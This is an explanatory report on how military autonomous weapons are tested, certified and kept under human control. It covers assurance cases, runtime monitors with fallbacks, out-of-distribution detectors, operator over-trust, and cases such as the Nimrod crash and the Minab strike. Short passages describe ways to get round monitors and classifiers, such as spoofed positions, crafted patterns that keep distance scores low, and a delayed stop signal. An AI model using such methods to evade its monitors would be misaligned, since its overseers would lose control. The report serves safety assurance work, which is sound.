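These flights are good evidence that a team can test a learned controller safely by starting in simulation, keeping pilots aboard and increasing the danger gradually. They are much weaker evidence of reliability. By the formula, 21 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 13 in 100, and even that assumes the same software flew every time. In fact, the team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average and retrained the controllers daily, according to The Washington Times (2024). Colonel James Valpiani, the test school's commandant, told Breaking Defense that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

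Preparing for test flights can matter as much as the flights themselves. The guidebook describes a team about to test an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews, the team applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for returning control safely to a human might itself be dangerous.

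### What auditors found

*Weapon Systems Testing*, a December 2025 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product and regularly ask users for feedback. Pentagon policies required some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely omitted them for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending.

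The auditors also examined eight weapon programs. Officials in nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for advice when planning how to develop and buy the weapon. Air Force testers said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said many programs put off testing while they dealt with other problems.

These delays would be especially damaging for a learned system. The manual calls for testers to have access to the training data and the model. Testers who can't see the training pictures can't confirm that none of them appear in the independent test set. If the battery's contract omits that access, the program office may have to buy it later from a company with little reason to sell it cheaply.

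The audit covered weapon testing in general, so it does not show how well any autonomous weapon was tested. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for formal agreements on continuous feedback from users. In November 2025 the defense secretary ordered simpler requirements and less oversight of testing, too late for GAO to assess the effects. That order and staff cuts in the operational test office could leave fewer independent people to notice a weak test.

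### Whether testing can ever be enough

The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Powerful computers can simulate trillions of scenarios, so the bigger problem is that a simulation contains only what its makers thought to include. Many of the worst failures are also very rare, and the guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible.

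Engineers cannot test every condition, so for older systems they rely on physics to predict results between the tested conditions. A bridge that holds three tonnes and five tonnes will also hold four. A learned classifier, however, may recognise a helicopter at two distances but fail at one in between.

Supporters of fielding such systems can reply that armed forces never test people exhaustively either. A pilot qualifies after a limited number of flights, none of which includes every possible storm. The guidebook proposes something similar for machines, called task-based certification. A system earns approval for particular tasks in particular conditions, and gains more as evidence accumulates. For the battery, the first certificates might look like this:

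| Task | Conditions | Invented test result | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose targets to the operator | Clear weather, day or night | 2 wrong proposals in 628 trials | Granted |
| Launch without approval | Clear weather, no friendly aircraft aloft | All safety trials passed | Granted |
| Launch without approval | Clear weather, friendly helicopters aloft | 3 wrong launches in 299 trials | Withheld |
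| Launch without approval | Fog | No trials | Withheld |

Keeping friendly aircraft on the ground does more for safety here than thousands of extra trials, because it removes the aircraft the battery might hit. The battery still needs tests for other hazards, such as an interceptor falling on the village.

The comparison with pilots has limits because a learned system may do a harder task well and fail at an easier one. An examiner who watches a pilot land in a crosswind can safely assume that the pilot recognises a runway, but a learned system's certificate supports fewer conclusions about untested abilities. Two certified tasks may also interfere with each other when the system performs them together. A certificate protects people only if someone notices when its conditions no longer apply, for instance when fog arrives halfway through an attack.

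Mathematical proof can cover some of what trials cannot. Formal verification examines every possible state of a model of the software, so engineers might prove that the launch program never issues a launch command after receiving a stop order. They cannot prove that the classifier recognises helicopters, because nobody can write an exact definition of what a helicopter looks like on camera.

Testing can provide enough evidence for a narrow task, in conditions a crew can recognise, when a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 is tolerable. It can't establish a rate of 1 in a million in an open-ended environment. A program office that needs such a low rate must rely mostly on the design, for example by physically preventing the launcher from pointing at a village.

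## The assurance case and the decision to field

When testing ends, somebody has to decide whether the weapon is safe enough to use. By then the evidence is spread across a hazard table, test reports, red-team findings and a cybersecurity authorisation, usually written by different teams. An assurance case brings this evidence into one argument. It states a claim about the system, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence for each. Engineers often draw the argument as linked boxes in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation, but it can also be presented in a table or a few pages of text.

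### A short case for the battery

Suppose the commander of the fictional airfield wants to use supervised mode, in which the battery launches unless the operator stops it. The program office's top claim is that supervised mode is acceptably safe at this airfield, in clear weather, during a declared attack. Officials have agreed that "acceptably safe" means, among other things, that the battery launches at a friendly aircraft in fewer than 1 in 500 attacks. The evidence below is invented.

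| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft land before the crew selects supervised mode | All landed in time in 60 exercises | The order to land reaches every pilot |
| If one is still flying, the battery rarely launches at it | 3 wrong launches in 299 trials | Helicopters fly in an attack as they did in the trials |
| Interceptors come down on empty ground | Simulated aborts matched 20 live firings | The map shows every house |
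| Launches stop when the operator orders it | A proof covering the launch program, and a repeat of the red team's attack on the stop signal | The red team tried what an enemy would try |
| The battery runs the software that testers examined | The installed files have the right signed fingerprint | The signing key is still secret |

Another branch of the argument would have to show that the battery stops enough attack drones.

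The first two sub-claims work together. Sixty exercises without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above about 5 in 100. Three wrong launches in 299 trials rule out a rate above about 2.6 in 100. If at most one aircraft is left flying, the chance of a wrong launch in any attack is no more than about:

5/100 × 2.6/100 = 1.3/1,000

That is about 1 in 770, which is within the limit, but the confidence that both rates hold at once is somewhat below 95 percent.

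### The doubt that defeats it

The radios worked in all 60 exercises. An enemy attacking the base would probably jam them, and a helicopter crew that never hears the order to land will keep flying towards the airfield. If this left a helicopter in the air in half of all attacks, the chance of a wrong launch could be as high as:

1/2 × 2.6/100 = 1.3/100

That is about 1 in 77, more than six times the limit. Engineers call a doubt like this a "defeater", and another 60 exercises with working radios would not resolve it.

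The program office could repeat the exercises under jamming. It could also lock out supervised mode until every aircraft in the flight log has landed, but then one missing helicopter would keep the battery in approval mode, where it would fail to launch interceptors at seven or more of twelve attack drones. The commander has to choose between the risk to the helicopter and the risk from the drones, and the assurance case should set out that choice before an attack.

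### Who accepts the remaining risk

In the American system, the rating of a safety risk determines who may accept it. A program manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

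A mistake in the analysis can therefore send the decision to the wrong person. For example, the risk of a launch at a friendly helicopter was rated serious until engineers accounted for spoofing during a mass attack, which raised the rating to high.

The authorising official separately accepts the cybersecurity risk, and senior reviewers approve the weapon unless it's exempt. A spoofed position report looks like a cybersecurity matter and the shootdown it could cause looks like a safety matter, so the officials responsible for each may assume that the other has dealt with the link between them. Everyone who signs should get the whole assurance case, including any unanswered defeaters.

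### York's method for learned components

The battery's second sub-claim depends largely on its classifier. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building that part of an assurance case. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, which Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, summarise. Applied to the battery, they look like this:

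| Stage | Work on the classifier |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which of the battery's safety requirements depend on the classifier |
| Safety requirements | Turn "do not launch at friendly aircraft" into a maximum error rate for each type of aircraft |
| Data management | Specify the pictures needed, and justify the choice |
| Model learning | Train several models, record the design decisions and pick the best |
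| Verification | Have a separate team test the chosen model on pictures its developers have not seen |
| Deployment | Test the model inside the battery and log its errors |

At each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with the evidence they have just gathered. If a requirement is not met, they return to an earlier stage.

The data stage checks whether the pictures are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Pictures from a different camera may not be relevant to the battery. A thousand correctly labelled pictures of helicopters are poorly balanced if only three were taken at dusk, and a set with no pictures taken in fog is incomplete for a foggy airfield.

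AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the wider safety case must show. The classifier could therefore pass all six stages even if the jammed radio invalidated the case for the battery.

### The extension to reinforcement learning

AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. A model that learns from rewards generates its own data by acting, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues' version for these models, replaces the datasets with separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

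They demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones:

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
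| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met every requirement in the general trials but missed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage to reconsider all three plans.

The results are not conclusive. With 1,000 trials, chance can move a success rate by about three percentage points either way, so 60.2 percent doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60. With 250 trials the margin is about six points, so 57.6 percent doesn't establish that the true rate is below 60. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the paper reports averages, and an average of 16 time steps could include many missions that exceeded the limit of 20.

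The verifiers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and checked it with software called PRISM. As printed, the formula for the first requirement uses the code for hitting the obstacle instead of the code for reaching the goal, so it requires a crash in at least 60 percent of missions. The error is probably only in the paper, since the reported results make sense. But a real military program could make the same error in its software and rigorously prove the wrong property.

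AMLAS-RL would suit the battery's learned scheduler, which decides what track to engage first, but Imrie and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded in October 2009 that escaping fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct, and that the design had put fuel dangerously close to the duct for decades.

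The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to find this kind of hazard. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had prepared it between 2001 and 2005. According to the review, the people involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, and saw their work as documenting that. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

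Haddon-Cave proposed calling the safety case a "risk case", so that its writers would start by looking for danger. He wanted it to be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the risk, and written with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also called for an independent regulator and for named individuals personally responsible for safety. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

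Renaming the case won't help if the people writing it still want a particular answer. Nancy Leveson, who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has argued that engineers told to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The battery's program office could give an outside team a week to try to defeat its case, and could record every doubt the team raised. If the team found nothing and nobody had changed the battery because of the case, officials should suspect that the case had become a formality.

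AMLAS makes it harder to keep an assurance case short because it generates evidence at six stages. The argument can still fit on a few pages, with the logs and test results attached. An official should be able to find the part about radio jamming without reading 1,000 pages about the classifier.

### Fewer independent testers

For major American weapons, much of the outside scrutiny comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests with real users. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to drop functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO counted the authorised civilian posts before and after:

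| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Cyber assessment recovered nearly all its posts, but land warfare, which would probably oversee a weapon like the airfield battery, has about a quarter of its former posts.

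The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. Several factors contributed to the removals, according to GAO, so the staff cuts do not account for all 92. A program can also leave such a list because its testing is over. The number of programs per authorised post still rose from about three to nearly four, though contractors also do some of the office's analysis.

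GAO asked whether Congress needs to require oversight of "middle tier" programs, which use a quicker route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and of other programs below the "major" category, including classified ones. A small autonomous weapon could easily fall into one of these groups.

Congress must also receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Members can learn from the report which weapons officials approved, but it does not replace a tester who can ask whether the radios were jammed.

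### The October 2026 audit of responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance for this approach, and the services and agencies are supposed to follow it.

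The main forum for solving shared problems, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the office responsible for the work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

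The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said no requirements for the project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Because the ten cases were selected from 378, they can't establish how common these gaps are. The survey asked about rules and plans, not performance, so it also can't show whether the four projects perform worse than the others.

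GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and how often it meets, and address its staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations, but it may not act quickly. According to GAO, an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for defining the AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

### Speed or stronger checks

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy argues mainly that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. According to GAO's summary, the strategy puts the department on a wartime footing, aims for an "AI first" fighting force, sets new timelines, and tells officials to measure what each AI capability adds to the mission. The department also wants to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

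Enemies adapt quickly, and a weapon cannot protect anyone while it is under review. At 20 flights a day, the battery's testers can complete 299 trials in 30 days, but not the 2,995 needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

GAO accepts the goal of faster adoption but considers responsible practice part of reaching it, because troops will adopt AI more quickly if they have good reason to trust it. The head of Anthropic made a sharper criticism in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today".

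The battery example can show what evidence would help decide between them. In the earlier example of a new attack drone, the retrained classifier prevented about 28 drones a week from passing without a launch against them. A 30-day review of the update would therefore let about 120 more through. Suppose one in 50 of those kills someone:

120 × 1/50 = 2.4 deaths

If the fault that testers fear would crash a helicopter with five people aboard, the review saves lives on balance only when its chance of preventing that crash is above 48 percent. Few reviews of a small update would have so high a chance. In peacetime, no attack drones arrive, so even a small chance of finding the fault justifies the wait, unless a war is likely to begin before the review ends.

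There is no figure for how often independent testers find serious faults that developers overlooked. The Pentagon could estimate it from past programs by counting the faults that independent tests found before fielding and those that appeared only afterwards, and it could also count the days each test added. It could also compare the programs removed from the oversight list with those that stayed on it, although officials did not choose which to remove at random. The case for shortening late tests is strong if they rarely find serious faults, but if they often do, the cuts to the test office will probably lead to deaths.

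### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument about speed became a legal dispute in 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It reportedly later asked the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei argued that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets without a human. He supported partially autonomous weapons, accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability. His statement included no error rates, and it dates from February 2026, so newer models would need new tests.

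The government's public replies were mostly about who should decide. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that the military "needs full access" to models that it builds into sensitive systems, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a supplier embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument about authority, since elected governments, unlike companies, answer for wars, but it leaves open how often a model would pick the wrong target.

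The best evidence for Amodei's practical point is that the Pentagon's manual for operational tests does not yet cover generative AI. Without accepted procedures, a program office would struggle to build an assurance case for a weapon run by Claude or any similar model. A contract permitting such use would not change that, and the weapon would still need senior review unless it was exempt. When the Congressional Research Service examined the dispute in April, no such model was publicly known to be in use in an autonomous weapon.

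A fair test would start with one narrow task, such as having a model check the battery's tracks before launch. Testers could then compare the share of wrong scores the model catches with the nine in ten that the operator catches.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under different laws, with opposite results so far. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's criticism, and the government plans to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

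On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions is not a risk the law covers. "Unreliable" here means that the model might refuse a task or the company might withhold the model, whereas Amodei was concerned about a model accepting a task and getting it wrong. Neither ruling settles whether current models are accurate enough to control a weapon.

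On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

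## Limits, monitors and human control during operation

A weapon can pass every review and still contain undiscovered faults. Engineers therefore build in ways to limit the harm when a fault appears in use, and give the operator a way to stop the weapon.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance places a complex controller, which engineers cannot fully verify, under a simple monitor that they can. The Department of Defense guidebook includes it among its recommended methods for carrying out tests, and it can stay in place once the weapon enters service. The arrangement has four parts:

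- The complex controller does the job. It may be a learned model.
- The trusted monitor measures a few things, such as height or distance, and compares them with a safety limit.
- The fallback is a simple action that engineers have shown to be safe.
- The switching rule sets the point at which the fallback takes over from the complex controller.

Suppose a learned program steers the fictional battery's interceptors, and one of them is chasing a drone towards the village at 100 metres per second. The monitor tracks its distance from the houses, and the fallback is a turn towards empty ground. Detecting the problem and sending a command takes half a second, and the turn takes another 2.5 seconds. Allowing 100 metres for errors in the measured position, the monitor has to order the turn at 400 metres:

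100 × (0.5 + 2.5) + 100 = 400 metres

Waiting until 200 metres to abandon an interception could put the interceptor over the houses. Abandoning at a kilometre would be safe, but it would stop many interceptions that posed no danger.

The monitor needs accurate measurements. If it takes the interceptor's position from satellite signals, an enemy can spoof them to hide how close the interceptor is to the houses, so the battery's own radar is a better source. The monitor also has to keep running if the complex controller crashes. Engineers can do this with code isolation, another method in the guidebook, which separates critical software from the rest.

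### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-documented military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which protects pilots from flying into the ground. Here the human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override the manoeuvre, according to Defence Blog.

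Fighter Sweep describes one case in which a student pilot lost control at about 17,000 feet. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet, when the aircraft was travelling at 652 knots. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. DefenceTalk reported an early forecast that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than forecast.

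The laboratory also states that 75 percent of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The 98 percent figure describes what the system should be able to do, and confirming it would require counting the crashes that happened despite the system as well as the saves. The saves are still evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive.

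Runtime assurance is unusually well suited to preventing ground collisions because the ground stays still, engineers have a map of it, and climbing is nearly always safe. The battery's monitor can also use a map to keep interceptors away from the village, but no map shows which radar tracks are friendly. Holding fire isn't a safe fallback either, because the track may be an attack drone. A monitor can therefore enforce the limits that engineers can state exactly, but the battery could still fire at a helicopter.

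### Limits on area, time, targets and shots

Fixed limits reduce that risk without having to recognise the helicopter. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limiting autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. For the battery, such limits might look like this:

| Limit | Invented rule | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Area | No interception over the village or in the helicopters' approach lane | A launch at a helicopter that strays from its lane |
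| Time | Supervised mode ends after 15 minutes unless the commander renews it | A launch at a friendly aircraft that arrives in the third minute |
| Target type | Radar must show a small object flying at 30 to 80 metres per second | A launch at a friendly scout of similar size and speed |
| Number of shots | The operator must release more interceptors after six launches | Six wrong launches |

The rule on target type uses radar measurements, so it can catch some of the classifier's mistakes. It does this mainly through its size limit, because a helicopter can easily fly within the permitted speeds.

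The limit on shots reduces the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose a bad update makes the battery treat every scout as an attack drone while ten scouts are in the air. The battery can destroy at most six before the operator has to intervene. But in an attack by twelve real drones, the operator must release more interceptors within seconds. The commander could raise the limit once friendly aircraft have landed.

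The crew also needs a stop control that does not depend on the software it stops. In the invented red-team exercise, attackers with full access delayed the stop signal by up to six seconds. A switch that physically cuts power to the firing circuits would prevent this kind of attack. It would not stop interceptors already in the air, which need a separate command to turn away.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

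Limits of this kind assume that the battery is working in the conditions its testers examined. A detector of unfamiliar inputs, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, tries to notice when it isn't. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review these detectors and separate three situations, using a car that reads traffic signs:

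| Situation | Traffic sign example | Equivalent at the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| The input lies outside the conditions the system was designed for | A Chinese sign, seen by a car built for Europe | Snow at a desert base |
| The conditions are within the design, but the training data barely covers them | A rare sign that appears in few training pictures | A helicopter photographed only three times at dusk |
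| The data covers the case, but the model failed to learn it | A sign lost when developers tuned the model for the best overall score | A common scout that the classifier still gets wrong |

Unfamiliar inputs can also come from the machine itself. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, sensor mountings that vibrate more as they wear, and software that assumes Celsius when another part of the system uses Fahrenheit.

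The simplest detector treats a low confidence score as a sign of unfamiliarity. It fails on anything that the classifier gets confidently wrong, such as the weather balloon that scores as a drone. Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training examples. Suppose the model describes each object with two numbers. Among pictures of attack drones, the first averages 50 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5, and the second averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3. A new object measures 55 and 39:

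√[((55 − 50)/5)² + ((39 − 30)/3)²] = √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2

If the threshold is 3, the detector flags the object. A real model uses hundreds of numbers, many of them related, so the calculation has to account for this.

Engineers score a detector by the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches and the share of familiar ones it wrongly flags. They also use a summary figure, the probability that the detector assigns a greater distance to a random unfamiliar input than to a random familiar one. This figure is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

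A detector with a good summary figure can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of the battery's next 1,000 tracks are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80 percent of them while flagging 5 percent of the rest. It raises 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones, and misses four unfamiliar tracks. The operator needs almost nine minutes to check all 65 alerts, which is easy if they are spread over a quiet week but impossible during an attack.

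Detectors miss cases mainly because a new input can resemble the training data. A friendly scout of a new design may look so much like the attack drones in the training pictures that its distance is small and the detector raises no alarm. Distance also doesn't help in the third situation in the table, where the pictures are familiar but the model is still wrong. An enemy with a copy of the software can design a pattern that fools the classifier and keeps the distance low. Testers choose the unfamiliar examples used to score a detector, so one that scores well by picking out balloons and snow may still miss the next model of drone.

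The battery needs a rule for what to do when the detector raises an alert. The safest rule for helicopters is to hold fire until the operator has checked the track, but this takes time.

### The operator's time budget

In clear weather the classifier can score a drone from 3 km. Suppose haze reduces this to 2 km. The drone flies at 50 metres per second, and the battery must destroy it before it comes within 500 metres. The system needs five seconds of tracking for a steady score, and an interceptor takes ten seconds to reach the target. The time left for a decision is:

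(2,000 − 500)/50 − 5 − 10 = 15 seconds

The operator needs eight seconds to check a track, so has time to check one drone properly. If four arrive together, the operator has less than four seconds for each.

A missile flying at 300 metres per second leaves no time at all:

| | Drone | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 metres per second | 300 metres per second |
| Time from 2 km to 500 metres | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
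| Tracking | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Interceptor flight | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time left to decide | 15 seconds | None (10 seconds too few) |

Even without an operator, the interceptor would reach the missile ten seconds too late. To intercept it, the battery would have to detect the missile at 5 km with no human decision, or at 7.4 km if the operator had eight seconds to decide. Better radar might therefore do more to keep the operator in control than a new rule on human control would.

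When there isn't time to judge each target, people must decide earlier. The commander decides whether to switch on supervised mode, which aircraft must land beforehand and how many shots to permit. The operator might also spend the 15 seconds deciding whether four tracks flying in formation are an attack, instead of checking each one. That is a real decision, but it would not save a friendly scout flying among them.

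### Vigilance and over-trust

An operator with enough time may still miss a mistake, because people are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report occasional double jumps. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and one in four during the second.

The battery's mistakes would be much rarer than Mackworth's jumps. If it scores 20 friendly flights a day and gets one in 100 wrong, it makes a mistake about once every five days. If three operators split each day into shifts, each sees a mistake about once in 15 shifts. After two weeks of correct scores, an operator would naturally trust the next one.

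John Hawley, the Army researcher who studied the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, found this kind of trust among Patriot crews. Automation had changed their job from operating the system to supervising it, but their training still relied heavily on routine drills. In a 2017 paper, he argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He based this conclusion on long experience with one weapon, not on a controlled experiment, but it fits what happened in 2003.

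One possible remedy comes from airport security, where screening machines occasionally insert a picture of a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to keep staff alert and measure how many weapons they catch. The battery could similarly show operators simulated helicopters mislabelled as attack drones, as long as an independent lock prevented a real launch at them. These tests would also measure how many mistakes operators catch, replacing the assumption that they catch nine in ten.

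Teaching crews to distrust the machine would not be enough, because people also misread correct data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending fighter.

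The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what the instruments showed. One operator had probably picked up a military signal from an aircraft on the ground, because the identification equipment was still pointed at the airport. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small screen, so someone had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

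In 2003, Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their system, while the Vincennes crew reported something different from what their system correctly showed. Both crews needed a display that made the underlying evidence easy to see, such as an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing.

### Human checking in the 2026 strikes on Iran

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 tested human checking on a much larger scale. Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence, suggests targets and helps match them with weapons, but does not fire them. According to O'Connor, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

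One strike on the first day, 28 February, hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ slightly.

The accounts largely agree that the target record was out of date. Defense One (2026) reported the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the school building had once belonged to the neighboring military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to The Decoder, an analyst noted the school in 2019, but the note never reached the target database.

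Reports disagree about the part AI played in the strike on the Iranian school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and others who said human analysts had put the compound on a list built up over decades and missed the changes in satellite pictures. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. Bloomberg's later reporting, which EconoTimes summarises, weakens that view. Its sources said Maven had recommended the site using the old record, and some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

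The accounts are compatible if people created the bad record and then relied on software that repeated it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. That headline goes further than the Bloomberg findings it summarises, which also cite old intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff as causes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

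| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did a US strike hit the school? | The UN mission says so, and the US commander testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack |
| Did a person approve the strike? | Officials say that commanders decide on all strikes, but the record for this one is unpublished |
| Did civilian-harm specialists check the site? | No, according to Bloomberg's sources |
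| Did anyone compare new satellite pictures with old ones? | Unknown |
| How long did anyone spend checking the target? | Unknown |
| How many of Maven's suggestions did reviewers reject? | Unknown |

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average does not measure how long each target was reviewed. Many people work in parallel, and reviewers normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses also told Congress that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control. These are informed judgements, and the Pentagon has released no measurements to test them. By 26 November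 it had not published its findings on Minab.

More time alone might not have saved the school, because a reviewer who spent an hour reading the same wrong record could still have approved the target. The check needed a separate source, such as a recent picture or a public map, and someone whose job was to look at it. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

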